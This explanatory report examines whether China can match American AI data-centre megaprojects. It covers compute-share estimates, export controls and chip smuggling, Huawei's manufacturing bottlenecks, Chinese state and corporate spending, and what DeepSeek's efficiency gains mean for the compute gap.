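# Will China match American AI megaprojects, and should it? The views of Western analysts

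## How far behind the United States is China in AI computing power?

Stargate is a plan to build data centres for artificial intelligence (AI) in the United States. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, announced it in January 2025 with the Japanese investment group SoftBank and the American software and cloud company Oracle. The partners put the cost at 500 billion dollars and chose Abilene, Texas, for the first site. Since then, Western analysts of Chinese technology have argued about whether China will build on the same scale and whether it should. Both arguments start from how much computing power China has now, which is hard to find out.

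AI compute is the processing capacity of the specialised chips used to create AI models (training) and run them for users (inference). With more compute, a developer can train larger models and serve more people. Epoch AI's *AI chips* estimates that the computing power sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024, so a country whose purchases only double each year is losing share.

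AI chips differ greatly in computing power, so analysts convert them into H100-equivalents (H100e), named after a widely used chip from the American company Nvidia. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* divides the number of 8-bit operations per second for which the maker rates a chip by the H100's rating, then multiplies by the number of chips. On this scale, Nvidia's newer B200 counts as about 2.5 H100e, and the Ascend 910C, from the Chinese company Huawei, as about 0.76. These figures reflect makers' ratings, not performance in use. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the software for Chinese chips as unstable and poorly documented, so H100e figures probably overstate how well those chips perform in practice.

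Abilene gives an idea of what China would have to match. In a 2025 list of AI sites, Epoch AI listed the second phase for 2026, with about 300,000 Nvidia chips equivalent to 760,000 H100e. A third phase would follow in 2027 and bring the site to perhaps 5 million H100e and 2.2 gigawatts of power, which Epoch called a very rough estimate. (One gigawatt is about what a million American homes use.) *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) ranks SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee as the largest AI data centre in the world, and its figures put that site at about 1.1 million H100e, so Abilene must have been running less than that by late 2026.

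### What the export controls restrict

China can't simply buy the same chips, because American and allied export controls limit its purchases of advanced AI chips, the machines that make them, and high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that sits beside a processor and feeds it data. The early American rules covered chipmaking equipment or single companies such as Huawei. The Commerce Department extended them in October 2022 to all chips above certain specifications and tightened the limits a year later, according to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). Nvidia then designed weaker chips that complied with the rules. In April 2025 the department began requiring a licence for one of these, the popular H20. Washington lifted that restriction in July, and Beijing responded by restricting H20 imports.

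The US and Chinese governments now both restrict Nvidia's sales to Chinese customers. Crawford (2026), in *WHERE ARE THE CHIPS NOW?*, cites a Reuters report that about 600,000 Nvidia H200 chips are in storage in Hong Kong, awaiting Beijing's permission to enter the mainland. The H200 has the same processing rating as the H100, so these chips alone amount to about 600,000 H100 equivalents (H100e).

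For years the controls applied to the physical chip, so a Chinese company could generally rent restricted chips in a data centre abroad. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's summary, explains that under a rule of 19 November 2026, data centres need a licence to use advanced chips to provide "significant" compute to companies with a headquarters or parent in China. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, except for qualifying American-owned buyers. BIS, the Commerce Department bureau that runs the controls, said the rule was meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around the restrictions on shipments (BIS 2026).

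### Who does the counting

Most of the numbers below come from Epoch AI, a research institute that publishes its data for free. SemiAnalysis covers the chip industry and sells its detailed supply data to subscribers, so outsiders can check only part of what it reports. Gregory Allen writes on AI policy at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, and favours export controls. ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast on China and technology, also has policy aims. Its *How Much Compute Does China Have?* calls for a scheme to establish who uses American compute. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, studies diffusion, the spread of a technology through the whole economy rather than its invention. Other evidence comes from the research organisations RAND and Brookings, and from Trivium China and Rhodium Group, which sell analysis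 of China to clients.

### Why the published shares differ

Between May 2025 and October 2026, Epoch AI published three figures for China's share of the world's AI compute, each counting something different. The sharp fall and partial recovery from one figure to the next therefore don't show that China's share collapsed and partly recovered.

| Published | What Epoch counted | United States | China |
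|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Known clusters, by location | about 75% | 15% |
| April 2026 | Chips held at the end of 2025, by owner | over 70% (five companies) | just over 5% |
| October 2026 | Compute acquired since 2022, by country | 72% | about 10% |

The May 2025 figures come from Epoch AI's list of the clusters it could identify, where a cluster is a group of AI chips that work together on one site. A cluster's location is a poor guide to where its users are. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), the paper behind the list, points out that customers can use many of the clusters remotely through cloud services. China also discloses little about its data centres, and the Federal Reserve (2026), whose staff reused the data, treats the Chinese figures as a lower bound. Even so, both later counts put China's share below 15%, probably because the list had also missed a lot of American capacity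 and because American companies bought chips faster through 2025.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates how many chips the big designers have sold, then divides them among owners using company accounts, analysts' reports and capital spending. Five American hyperscalers, the companies that run very large cloud data centres, hold over 70% of the total computing power. Google alone holds the equivalent of around 5 million Nvidia H100 chips. All mainland Chinese customers together hold just over 5% of the total, less than any one of the five. Huawei overtook Nvidia during 2025 as the main source of rated computing power in China.

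This method leaves out more on the Chinese side than the other two. Epoch excludes smuggled chips and credits rented chips to the cloud company that owns them, so chips that Chinese firms rent abroad are not counted as theirs. The Chinese total covers only chips from Nvidia, AMD and Huawei, so it omits smaller Chinese chipmakers. Few companies publish their chip sales, and Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes all the sales figures as estimates, often with significant uncertainty. Epoch also counts a chip when its designer books the sale, which can be months before anyone switches it on.

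The October 2026 figures in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* combine customs records with an estimate of China's own production. Makers send nearly all advanced AI chips through Taiwan for packaging, the step that mounts the processor for use, so trade records can show where the chips went next. 何 (2026) reports in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*, a Taiwanese news article on the estimate, that the American share of new compute rose to 78% in the first half of 2026, so the gap is still widening. According to the same article, China has about 18% of the world's AI chips but about 10% of their computing power, so the average chip in China is roughly half as powerful as the average chip elsewhere.

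Customs records list a shipment's next destination, which may not be its final one, and they do not show who uses the chips once they are running. The 10% figure is still the best of the three for measuring what China has obtained, because it covers several years and includes domestic chips. The 5% figure is narrower and covers what Chinese companies own through legal channels.

### How much smuggling adds

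Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers brought chips equivalent to 660,000 Nvidia H100s into China through 2025, which would be about a third of China's total computing power. Its 90% confidence range runs from 290,000 to 1.6 million.

The estimate blends two approaches. One starts with chips diverted from legitimate supply chains. Indictments and press investigations allege the diversion of almost 300,000 H100e, most of it in two cases. American prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting 2.5 billion dollars' worth of Nvidia chips, and Bloomberg reported tens of thousands of chips missing from the Malaysian data centres of Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company. Epoch reduces this total because some allegations are unproven and some of the chips may never have reached China, then scales it up to account for undetected cases. It guesses that about a quarter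 of diversion is detected, a median assumption based partly on research on tax evasion, with a range of 10% to 80%. This approach gives a median of about 530,000 H100e.

The other approach starts with sellers in China, where selling the restricted chips is legal and reporters have talked to vendors. Epoch multiplies the likely number of vendors (38 to 150 in 2024) by the likely sales volume of each, then adds an allowance for buyers who arrange their own imports. This gives an estimate of about 700,000, with an even wider range.

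The agreement between the two is somewhat reassuring, but agreement with other people's estimates is weaker evidence because they are not fully independent. ChinaTalk's analyst Aqib Zakaria estimated 452,000 H100e through 2025 by building on a 2024 estimate from the Center for a New American Security, another Washington think tank. Epoch modelled the resale half of its own work on the same study.

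*No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), from SemiAnalysis, states that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips ended up in China. It doesn't convert this to H100e, but the figure can be roughly estimated. An H100 is rated at 700 watts, and Epoch estimates that a data centre draws about twice the rated power of its chips. At that rate, 1.5 gigawatts would supply at least a million H100s, and more H100e if many of the chips are newer models. That is towards the top of Epoch's range, and it includes chips that arrived in 2026.

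The public part of SemiAnalysis's evidence is a mismatch in trade statistics. Taiwan records the country it ships a server to, while China records the country where the server was made, so a Taiwanese server that reaches China through Malaysia counts as trade between Taiwan and China only in China's statistics. China reports 75 times as much server trade from Taiwan as Taiwan does. The same customs code covers ordinary, unrestricted servers, but Nanos and colleagues point to average prices of 350,000 to 450,000 dollars a unit on the Malaysian and Indonesian routes, far too much for an ordinary server. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* found a similar gap for 2024 and 2025, when China recorded 3.8 billion dollars of server imports from Malaysia and Malaysia recorded 0.6 billion of exports.

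Smuggling also explains much of the gap between the 5% and the 10%. Epoch estimates that the 300,000 H100e of alleged smuggling equal a quarter of what China bought legally or made itself, which implies a legal stock of about 1.2 million H100e at the end of 2025. Its median estimate of 660,000 smuggled H100e equals 3% of the world's stock, which implies a world total of about 22 million. With that median estimate added to the legal stock, China has about 1.9 million H100e, or between 8% and 9% of the world total. The upper bound of 1.6 million smuggled H100e would raise China's share to about 13%, still well below Google's.

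### China's official total

China publishes a number of its own. Tao (2025), in *China's AI compute centers*, reports that the country had reached 788 EFLOPS by June 2025, at 16-bit precision (FP16). One EFLOPS is a billion billion operations per second. The figure was part of the data released at the 2025 China Computing Power Conference, an annual event with the backing of China's industry ministry. An H100 performs 989 trillion such operations per second (989 TFLOP/s), so the conversion is a single division:

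788 × 10¹⁸ ÷ (989 × 10¹²) ≈ 797,000

China's official total in mid-2025 was therefore equivalent to about 800,000 H100e. Epoch's figure of 1.2 million for China's legal stock is for six months later, which explains some of the difference. Tao also cites a projection by the market research firm IDC of 1,037 EFLOPS for the end of 2025, or about 1.05 million H100e, which is quite close to Epoch's figure.

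The closeness of the two totals is weak evidence that either is right, because the official one covers computing power in China, while Epoch's covers chips that Chinese companies own. Officials may have counted chips from small domestic makers that Epoch leaves out, or smuggled ones, and they may have missed clusters that companies keep private. *More than Meets the AI* (Hanso, 2025) gives China's national target for 2025 as 300 EFLOPS. China's total is more than twice that number, but the two can't be compared directly because the target is in 32-bit operations, and chips do fewer of those per second than the lower-precision operations used for the total.

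The official series shows a gap similar in size to the one in Epoch's. IDC expects China to reach 2,782 EFLOPS by 2028, or about 2.8 million H100 equivalents. Google had nearly twice that at the end of 2025.

### One site from above: Horinger

Analysts can look at the roof of a single data centre to help estimate its computing power, whereas national totals depend on sales estimates and customs forms. Huawei's data centre at Horinger, near Hohhot in Inner Mongolia, is probably one of the largest in China. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates its capacity at 81,000 H100 equivalents in August 2026, with 170 megawatts of power for computing equipment and a cost of 6.4 billion dollars.

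Cottier and Bye obtained high-resolution satellite images of the campus and studied the cooling equipment. AI servers pack more than ten times as much power into the same space as average servers, and the heat must be removed. The type, size and number of cooling units on a building give an estimate of how much heat they remove, and therefore of how much power the servers inside can draw. The campus has three zones of nearly identical three-storey buildings. The roofs in the north zone have few or no cooling units, so Cottier and Bye ruled out powerful AI chips in those buildings. Four complete buildings in the other two zones had cooling for 286 megawatts.

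A finished building may still be empty, so Epoch AI also looked for signs that the buildings were in use. One satellite image showed what seemed to be water vapour above a cooling tower. Others showed coloured "ghosts" on the tower fans, which appear when a fan moves while the satellite takes its picture. Epoch AI also noted cars parked outside. Three of the four buildings were running by August. Epoch AI then cut the capacity to about 76%, the reported share of server racks in use in the district, which gives the 170 megawatts.

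Identifying the chips is the weakest step in the estimate, because satellite images don't show what is in the racks. Cottier and Bye assumed that Huawei had filled each building with the Ascend chips it was selling about four months earlier. That gives 105,000 of the 910C, about 11% of all the 910Cs Huawei had sold, and 8,000 of the older 910B. Their 90% confidence range for the site is 36,000 to 141,000 H100e.

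Colossus 2, the largest American site, has about fourteen times Horinger's computing power on the central estimate, and about eight times even at the top of that range. Cottier and Bye searched the main Chinese data-centre hubs for anything bigger than Horinger and found only two sites likely to match or slightly exceed it, one at Ulanqab and another Huawei campus at Wuhu. The United States as a whole has acquired about seven times as much compute as China, so China's compute also seems to be in smaller pieces, which matters to anyone who wants to train one very large model in one place. Epoch expects Horinger to reach 141,000 H100e in early 2028, once another building with newer Ascend chips opens.

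## Could state money close the gap?

State money probably won't close the gap before 2030. China's government could raise much more than it has so far, but Chinese companies can't make or import enough advanced chips to spend it on. In 2026 the largest of these companies raised their spending sharply and still couldn't get enough chips.

### What the companies spend

Capital expenditure (capex) is a company's spending on long-lived assets, which for large technology companies now means mainly data centres and chips. The big Chinese internet companies' capex was about a sixth of their American counterparts' in 2020 and about a tenth by 2024, according to an article by the Jinduan Research Institute, a Chinese commentator. Jeffrey Ding presented the article to English readers in *The AI Deflation of China's Tech Giants*, an issue of his ChinAI newsletter. By Jinduan's count, Google, Microsoft,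 Meta and Amazon spent 5.36 trillion yuan over five years, and seven Chinese companies spent 630 billion.

Ding is wary of the article. Writers in this genre often give no sources, and he couldn't confirm Jinduan's claim that no more than 15% of Chinese companies use AI. He also found it odd that the seven companies include the video app Kuaishou but not ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. ByteDance is one of the main Chinese buyers of AI chips, so the real gap was probably narrower than ten to one.

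Jinduan blames the companies and treats the export controls as mostly an "excuse". Tencent, the owner of WeChat, spent 168.1 billion yuan in 2024 on share buybacks, dividends and debt repayments, more than twice its capex. In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, written for the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, in December 2025, McGuire concluded instead that Chinese companies invest little because they can't get the chips that a modern data centre needs. DeepSeek's founder has also said that his company's problem is chips rather than money.

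Spending in 2026 fits McGuire's explanation better. Goldman Sachs' *China’s AI Providers Expected to Invest $70 Billion in Data Centers* (2025) forecast that China's top internet companies would invest over 70 billion dollars in 2026, or 15% to 20% of what American hyperscalers would spend. Chinese and American companies have both gone well past those levels. Tencent's capex reached 81.4 billion yuan in the third quarter, more than six times the figure a year earlier, according to Yicai Global's *Tencent’s Capex to Remain at Peak Levels Through 2027*. Alibaba spent 50.5 billion yuan in the same quarter, up 60%, according to 饶's *云业务利润倍增、千问百亿投入，阿里Q3资本开支504.77亿* (2026). Together they spent about 20 billion dollars in three months. At this rate, the two companies would pass Goldman's annual forecast for the whole group, but they would still spend only about a tenth as much as the American hyperscalers,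 whose capex for 2026 is heading for 760 billion dollars.

Neither company is holding back its cash any more. Tencent's capex for the quarter was larger than its operating profit. Alibaba's free cash flow was negative 34.5 billion yuan, and in August it sold HK$80 billion of new shares to pay for AI. Alibaba listed the rising cost of chip components among the reasons for its spending, so some of the extra money has gone on higher prices.

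Yet in November Alibaba's chief executive, Wu Yongming, said the company might lower its long-term targets for computing power and its total investment, because rules on compute were changing around the world. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said that restrictions on advanced chips would affect training and that the company's next model might take longer to release. Although executives have an obvious reason to blame regulators for delays, a company that has just raised money for data centres and then considers building fewer probably isn't short of money.

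### What the state has promised

In January 2025, the month of the Stargate announcement, the state-owned Bank of China promised 1 trillion yuan of financing for the AI industry over five years, or about 27 billion dollars a year. Local projects are expensive too. The best known, a cluster of data centres at Wuhu in eastern China, has a headline cost of 37 billion dollars.

Bloomberg reported in June 2026 that the National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning agency, was drafting a bigger national plan for a 2-trillion-yuan (295-billion-dollar) network of AI data centres. According to The Next Web's *China is drafting a $295bn plan to build AI data centres* (2026), the state telecoms companies China Mobile and China Telecom would operate most of it, and the government would pay for it largely by issuing debt. Chinese suppliers would have to provide at least 80% of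 the core technology, including the chips. The plan would join the country's scattered computing sites into a single network by 2028.

Trivium China wrote in *China's USD 295 billion AI buildout is old news* (2026) that officials had already given that total in January 2025, when they launched guidelines for national data infrastructure. It also called the sum "peanuts". Over five years, it comes to about 60 billion dollars a year, compared with 760 billion dollars of capital spending by American hyperscalers in 2026.

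That comparison is slightly unfair to China, because it compares a state plan with private spending and leaves out what Alibaba and Tencent spend. Chinese data centres are also cheaper to build. But the plan and the two companies' current spending together come to only about 140 billion dollars a year, less than a fifth of the American figure.

Xinhua's *China's computing power networks to see 4 trln yuan* (2026) reports a larger figure, which a spokesperson for the planning agency gave on 31 July. The spokesperson said that China's computing networks would receive 4 trillion yuan (589 billion dollars) of new direct investment between 2026 and 2030, or about 118 billion dollars a year. This is a forecast of total investment rather than a promise of state funds, and the spokesperson said that companies would provide most of it. It therefore probably overlaps with the June plan and the companies'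 own capex, in which case adding all three would count some of the money twice. Beijing doesn't appear to have announced anything larger since.

### Why Huawei can't make enough chips

In July 2025 Epoch AI argued that manufacturing and software would hold China back for at least the next few years, whatever the subsidies. Chipmakers print circuits with lithography machines. The Dutch company ASML makes almost all the advanced ones and can't sell them to China, so Huawei's main manufacturer, the Chinese company SMIC, has to use older equipment. SMIC's reported yield, the share of chips that work, was below 50%, compared with 90% at Taiwan's TSMC for the same generation of chip.

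Huawei's software, CANN, appeared twelve years after Nvidia's CUDA and has had far fewer users to find its faults. According to Epoch AI's 2026 study of Huawei, DeepSeek tried to train a model on Ascend chips but couldn't complete a run, even with help from Huawei's engineers.

Huawei made more chips in 2025 than most outsiders expected. The US Commerce Department had predicted 200,000, and people familiar with Huawei's plans said 300,000 to 400,000. Epoch now estimates 800,000, the figure McGuire used as a deliberately aggressive assumption. Many of the parts were foreign, so this doesn't show that Chinese factories had caught up. Huawei had obtained processors from TSMC through a shell company, and Chinese firms had stockpiled about 13 million stacks of foreign high-bandwidth memory (HBM) before the American ban on selling it to China took effect.

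SemiAnalysis had already identified memory as the weak point in 2025. According to McGuire, it estimated that Huawei could produce up to 1.5 million processor dies (single pieces of silicon) that year but only 200,000 to 300,000 finished chips, because it didn't have enough HBM. The estimate for finished chips now looks much too low, perhaps because the stockpile supplied more chips than SemiAnalysis assumed, but Epoch also finds that memory is the bottleneck.

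Epoch's median estimate for 2026 is 1.5 million Huawei chips. It built this up from the memory available for each type:

| Chip | Memory | Units in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled | 430,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 |

Only about one chip in six has Chinese HBM. The 950PR has no HBM, which makes it suitable mainly for the first stage of inference, when a model reads the user's prompt. Both versions of the 950 also have about half the rated performance of an H100, which is less than the older 910C. Huawei shrank the processor, probably because smaller dies are less likely to contain a defect. Epoch calls its smuggling figures highly speculative, but they account for a modest part of the total.

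Those 1.5 million chips provide about 880,000 H100e of computing power. Nvidia will ship 5.9 million much stronger chips, which provide 23 million H100e, so Huawei's total computing power is less than 4% of Nvidia's. Even at the ends of Epoch's ranges most favorable to Huawei, it reaches only 6%.

Money can help with memory, though slowly. CXMT, China's largest memory maker, was putting 5,000 silicon wafers a month into HBM at the end of 2025, and SemiAnalysis expects 100,000 a month in 2028. Epoch still finds that Huawei would make only about 1 million H100e in 2028 if it relied on Chinese HBM, or 1% of Nvidia's output. The reason is that Nvidia's chips are improving at the same time. In 2026 Nvidia has 73 times as much usable HBM as Chinese suppliers can give Huawei, and gets 2.7 times as much computing power from each gigabyte. By 2028 the first number falls to 11 but the second rises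 to 9:

2026: 73 × 2.7 ≈ 200

2028: 11 × 9 ≈ 100

Nvidia's lead over what Huawei can make with Chinese HBM therefore shrinks from about 200 times to about 100. If Huawei also smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of HBM in 2028, at a cost of over $40 billion, it would reach about 11% of Nvidia's output. Epoch considers smuggling on that scale implausible.

CSIS took Huawei's prospects more seriously in early 2025. Its *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* recounts a February meeting at which Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, told Xi Jinping that he was leading more than 2,000 companies towards at least 70% self-sufficiency in semiconductors by 2028. CSIS concluded that export controls could at best slow Huawei and SMIC.

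Huawei's near-doubling of output in 2026 supports that conclusion, which is compatible with Epoch's numbers because self-sufficiency measures the share of China's chip supply that is made in China. A country could make 70% of the chips it uses and still have far fewer than it wants.

### What 60 billion dollars a year would buy

Epoch's cost and capacity figures for Huawei's data centre at Horinger give a rough price for Chinese computing power:

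6.4 billion ÷ 81,000 ≈ 79,000 dollars per H100e

60 billion ÷ 79,000 ≈ 760,000 H100e

One year of the June plan would therefore pay for about 86% of everything Huawei makes in 2026. This assumes that all the money goes on AI data centres, that they cost as much as Horinger, and that Huawei supplies every chip.

The last assumption is too strict, since other Chinese companies also make AI chips. Epoch assumes in its model that Huawei accounts for about 80% of China's production, which would bring the national total to around 1.1 million H100e. The plan would use about 70% of that and leave some 340,000 for everyone else. At the same price, Tencent and Alibaba's current spending would buy about 1 million H100e a year. Some of that money goes to ordinary servers and sites abroad, but there is already more money available than Chinese chips to spend it on.

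Epoch AI probably calculated Horinger's cost by multiplying its estimate of the site's power by a standard rate, rather than using Huawei's actual bills. It gives costs for several dates, and each works out to about 38 million dollars per megawatt of the site's power at that date. Any error in the power estimate would therefore carry over into the cost.

The conclusion doesn't depend much on the exact price. If Chinese data centres cost half as much, 60 billion dollars would pay for about 1.5 million H100e, more than China makes in a year, and chips would be an even tighter limit. Epoch's projection for Horinger in 2028 implies a higher price of 94,000 dollars per H100e, at which the money would still buy about 640,000.

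At the same price, Wuhu's 37 billion dollars should buy about 470,000 H100e, nearly six times Horinger's capacity. But Epoch's satellite search suggested that Huawei's campus in Wuhu would match Horinger or slightly exceed it. Either other companies own a great deal of computing power in Wuhu, or the 37 billion dollars includes unspent money and the cost of things other than AI chips.

### Ways around the shortage

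China has plenty of electricity, while a lack of it often holds back American projects. Goldman Sachs expected the power capacity of China's data centres to grow by 30% in 2025, to 30 gigawatts. At Horinger's cost per megawatt, a year of spending under the June plan would add only about 1.6 gigawatts. Cheap power also makes inefficient chips more practical. By Epoch's 2025 figures, the Ascend 910C does about half as many operations per unit of electricity as Nvidia's B200. But power can't replace missing chips, and new data centres without them would sit idle, as some in China already do.

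Huawei also makes up for weak chips by linking more of them. Its CloudMatrix 384 system connects 384 Ascend 910C chips across 16 racks, while Nvidia's standard system connects 72 chips in one rack. On paper, Huawei's system provides about 290 H100e, and Nvidia's provides about 180 with B200 chips. SemiAnalysis found that each Huawei chip could send data to the others at 400 gigabytes a second, less than half the speed of Nvidia's links.

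A newer Huawei system, due at the end of 2026, will connect up to 8,192 chips. Huawei can't give every pair of chips a full-speed connection at that size, so data moving between distant chips has to pass through shared links that may be congested. Performance depends on the task and the software, and Huawei hasn't published the measurements needed to judge it. Epoch still thinks Huawei competes best on large systems. These systems make better use of chips but don't increase the supply of them. Even on his aggressive assumptions, McGuire expected Huawei to make fewer than 5,000 CloudMatrix systems by 2027, against almost 300,000 comparable Nvidia racks.

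Renting chips abroad was a much easier way round the controls until the American rule of November 2026 restricted it a lot. *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) puts the threshold for a licence at 12 million units of "aggregate TPP", a measure of processing power. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the limit is roughly 760 H100s, far too few to train a leading model. Data centres that already serve Chinese customers have 90 days, until about mid-February 2027, to get a licence. The rule exempts the recommendation systems that online shops and social media companies use. Lau said that the advanced compute available to Tencent had fallen whether it rented or built abroad.

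Legal imports could add computing power faster than anything else. Donald Trump announced in December 2025 that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers, and the US government later approved ten companies. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, reported the first deliveries in August. Each company could apparently buy up to 100,000 chips but had to keep most of them outside mainland China.

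In November, Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company had since stopped shipping these chips to China and had left them out of its forecast, according to Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Nvidia had sold 2.4 billion dollars' worth in the previous quarter. Several big Chinese internet companies have received about 10,000 H200s each, but Beijing has yet to give permission for the 600,000 or so in Hong Kong.

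Those waiting chips are worth about two-thirds of Huawei's 2026 output, so part of China's shortage is the government's own choice. McGuire had argued that Beijing refused Nvidia's weaker H20 chips to negotiate for better ones. That is harder to believe now that Beijing has been offered much better chips and is holding most of them back. Reuters' explanation, that Beijing wants to depend less on American technology, fits better and is consistent with the 80% rule in the June plan.

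China's prospects after 2030 are less clear. Epoch doesn't expect China to produce its own advanced lithography machines before then. Until it does, SMIC can fit only about half as many transistors into the same area as TSMC. Huawei is trying to get around this limit with LogicFolding, which stacks two layers of circuits. It has used the technique in a 2026 phone chip and reports 54% more transistors in the same area. China can still import most of the machines that bond the layers together.

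AI chips are much harder to stack than phone chips because they are larger. Epoch gives an example in which 70% of phone chips work. At the same defect density, only 12% of large AI dies would work, and about 1% of stacked pairs. Huawei plans its first stacked Ascend for 2030.

Memory may improve sooner. Epoch calculates that Huawei could make the equivalent of 12 to 18 million Nvidia H100 chips in 2030 in an optimistic scenario where China's production of high-bandwidth memory grows 18-fold between the end of 2026 and the end of 2030. That would be at least 13 times Huawei's 2026 output, and 12% to 18% of what Epoch expects Nvidia to make in 2028.

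## Did DeepSeek's efficiency change the compute race?

A country that is short of chips can try to get more out of each one by improving algorithmic efficiency, which means reducing the compute needed to reach a given level of performance. On 20 January 2025 DeepSeek, a small laboratory in Hangzhou that grew out of the hedge fund High-Flyer, released R1, a model that reasons step by step before it answers and that roughly matched OpenAI's o1. Many people thought DeepSeek had caught up with the best American models for about 6 million dollars, and had improved efficiency so much that the number of chips hardly mattered any more and nobody needed a megaproject like Stargate. A week after the release, Nvidia lost more than 600 billion dollars of market value in a day.

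### Where the 6 million dollars comes from

The figure is for V3, the model from December 2024 on which DeepSeek built R1. DeepSeek's *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives the training time as 2.788 million hours on Nvidia H800 chips and assumes a rental price of 2 dollars an hour:

2.788 million × 2 dollars = 5.576 million dollars

The H800 is a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China after the first export controls. It computes as fast as an H100 but exchanges data with other chips more slowly. DeepSeek ran 2,048 of them for about two months.

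DeepSeek said plainly that the sum leaves out earlier research and experiments. It also leaves out salaries, data and the price of the hardware. R1 needed further training on top of V3, and DeepSeek didn't say at the time how much compute that took. CSIS says the sum also omits V3's own fine-tuning, but DeepSeek's report includes 5,000 GPU hours for it, worth about 10,000 dollars.

*DeepSeek Debates* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025), from SemiAnalysis, estimated that DeepSeek and High-Flyer shared around 50,000 Nvidia Hopper chips, with servers costing about $1.6 billion. About 10,000 were H100s, 10,000 were H800s and 30,000 were H20s, at least some of them still on order. An H20 has only about 15% of an H100's rated computing power, so the whole stock would be equivalent to roughly 24,500 H100s.

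CSIS notes that these numbers rest on anonymous industry sources. Patel and colleagues only "believe" the chip count, but they are "confident" that DeepSeek had spent well over 500 million dollars on hardware. Even 500 million dollars is about 90 times the famous figure. This spending doesn't make the V3 result less efficient, because a company uses its chips for years and for many purposes, and the final training run was small.

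### How DeepSeek saved compute

The largest saving in training came from a design called mixture of experts. Models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and an ordinary model uses all of its parameters (the numbers it learns in training) on every token. A mixture-of-experts model contains many small sub-networks, called experts, and a router that sends each token only to the experts it scores highest for that token. V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion on each token, so each token takes roughly an eighteenth of the computation it would take if the model used all of them.

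Other companies had built such models before DeepSeek. The router often keeps choosing the same few experts, which leaves the chips that hold the others mostly idle. Developers usually penalise this imbalance during training, but a strong penalty makes the model worse. DeepSeek instead adds a small correction to each expert's score, lowering it when the expert has too much work and raising it when the expert has too little.

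Multi-head latent attention mainly makes a model cheaper to run. To write each token, a model uses information about all the earlier ones, which it keeps in memory to avoid recomputing it. In a long conversation, this information takes up a lot of space. DeepSeek's method stores a compressed version and reconstructs the details when needed. Patel and colleagues estimate that this cuts the memory required by about 93%, which lets one chip serve more users at once.

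DeepSeek also did much of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, as American laboratories already did, and wrote software that lets chips keep computing while data moves between them. The software made up for the H800's slow links, which CSIS takes as good evidence that DeepSeek did use H800s.

### Why most analysts still expected compute to matter

CSIS, SemiAnalysis and the AI policy researchers Heim and Huang, writing in ChinaTalk, all accepted that DeepSeek's advances were real, but none of them thought that large data centres had become unnecessary. Models had been getting cheaper for years. CSIS cites an Epoch AI estimate that better methods make models three times as efficient each year. SemiAnalysis uses a factor of four and reports that Dario Amodei, the head of the American AI company Anthropic, puts it at up to ten. CSIS found DeepSeek's advance surprising because it came from China.

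V3 may have been a little ahead of the cost trend. DeepSeek compared it with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic had released six months earlier and which cost tens of millions of dollars to train. If Sonnet cost $20 million, a similar model six months later should cost about $12 million if costs fall by a factor of three a year, or about $6 million at Amodei's factor of ten. V3's $5.6 million is at the low end of that range, though the figure for Sonnet is too vague to show much more.

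DeepSeek published its methods in detail, and Patel and colleagues expected Western labs to copy them almost immediately. CSIS argued that American companies might benefit more because they could apply the methods to many more chips. Heim and Huang distinguish two effects of efficiency gains. Smaller developers can reach capabilities they couldn't afford before (the "access effect"), and developers with large clusters can build more capable models than before (the "performance effect").

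Companies could keep the savings from DeepSeek's efficiency or spend them on more compute. Under the Jevons paradox, using a resource more efficiently can raise total demand for it. CSIS noted that Microsoft, Google, Meta and Amazon announced plans to spend nearly 50% more in 2025 than in 2024, and that rental prices for H100 chips rose after DeepSeek's release. Companies prepare such budgets months ahead, so the spending plans are weak evidence that DeepSeek raised demand. The rental prices are better evidence because they rose as customers started running DeepSeek's models. Patel and colleagues thought people were overstating the Jevons paradox, but that it was closer to the truth than predictions of a chip glut.

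### What a threefold gain does to the ratio

Suppose the United States has five times as many chips as China, and a new method gets three times as much out of each chip. If both countries use it, the American lead in effective compute doesn't change:

(5 × 3) ÷ (1 × 3) = 5

If only China uses it, the lead shrinks:

5 ÷ (1 × 3) ≈ 1.7

The second result lasts only until American companies adopt the method, which shouldn't take long when DeepSeek publishes it. CSIS also reports that American companies had already discovered some of DeepSeek's techniques and kept them secret. If only the United States had a threefold efficiency gain, its lead would grow to fifteen to one.

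This calculation assumes that each country progresses independently, but distillation lets one developer benefit from another's compute. The developer trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one, and so gets some of the benefit of the compute used to build it. OpenAI said in January 2025 that it was reviewing signs that DeepSeek had done this with OpenAI's models. CSIS considers the evidence quite strong, because early DeepSeek models often answered that they were ChatGPT. However, they could also have learned this from web pages containing ChatGPT's answers. CSIS compares the worst case to a drug industry without patents, where one company pays for the research and others sell cheap copies. Distillation helps a follower stay close, but only while there is a stronger model to copy.

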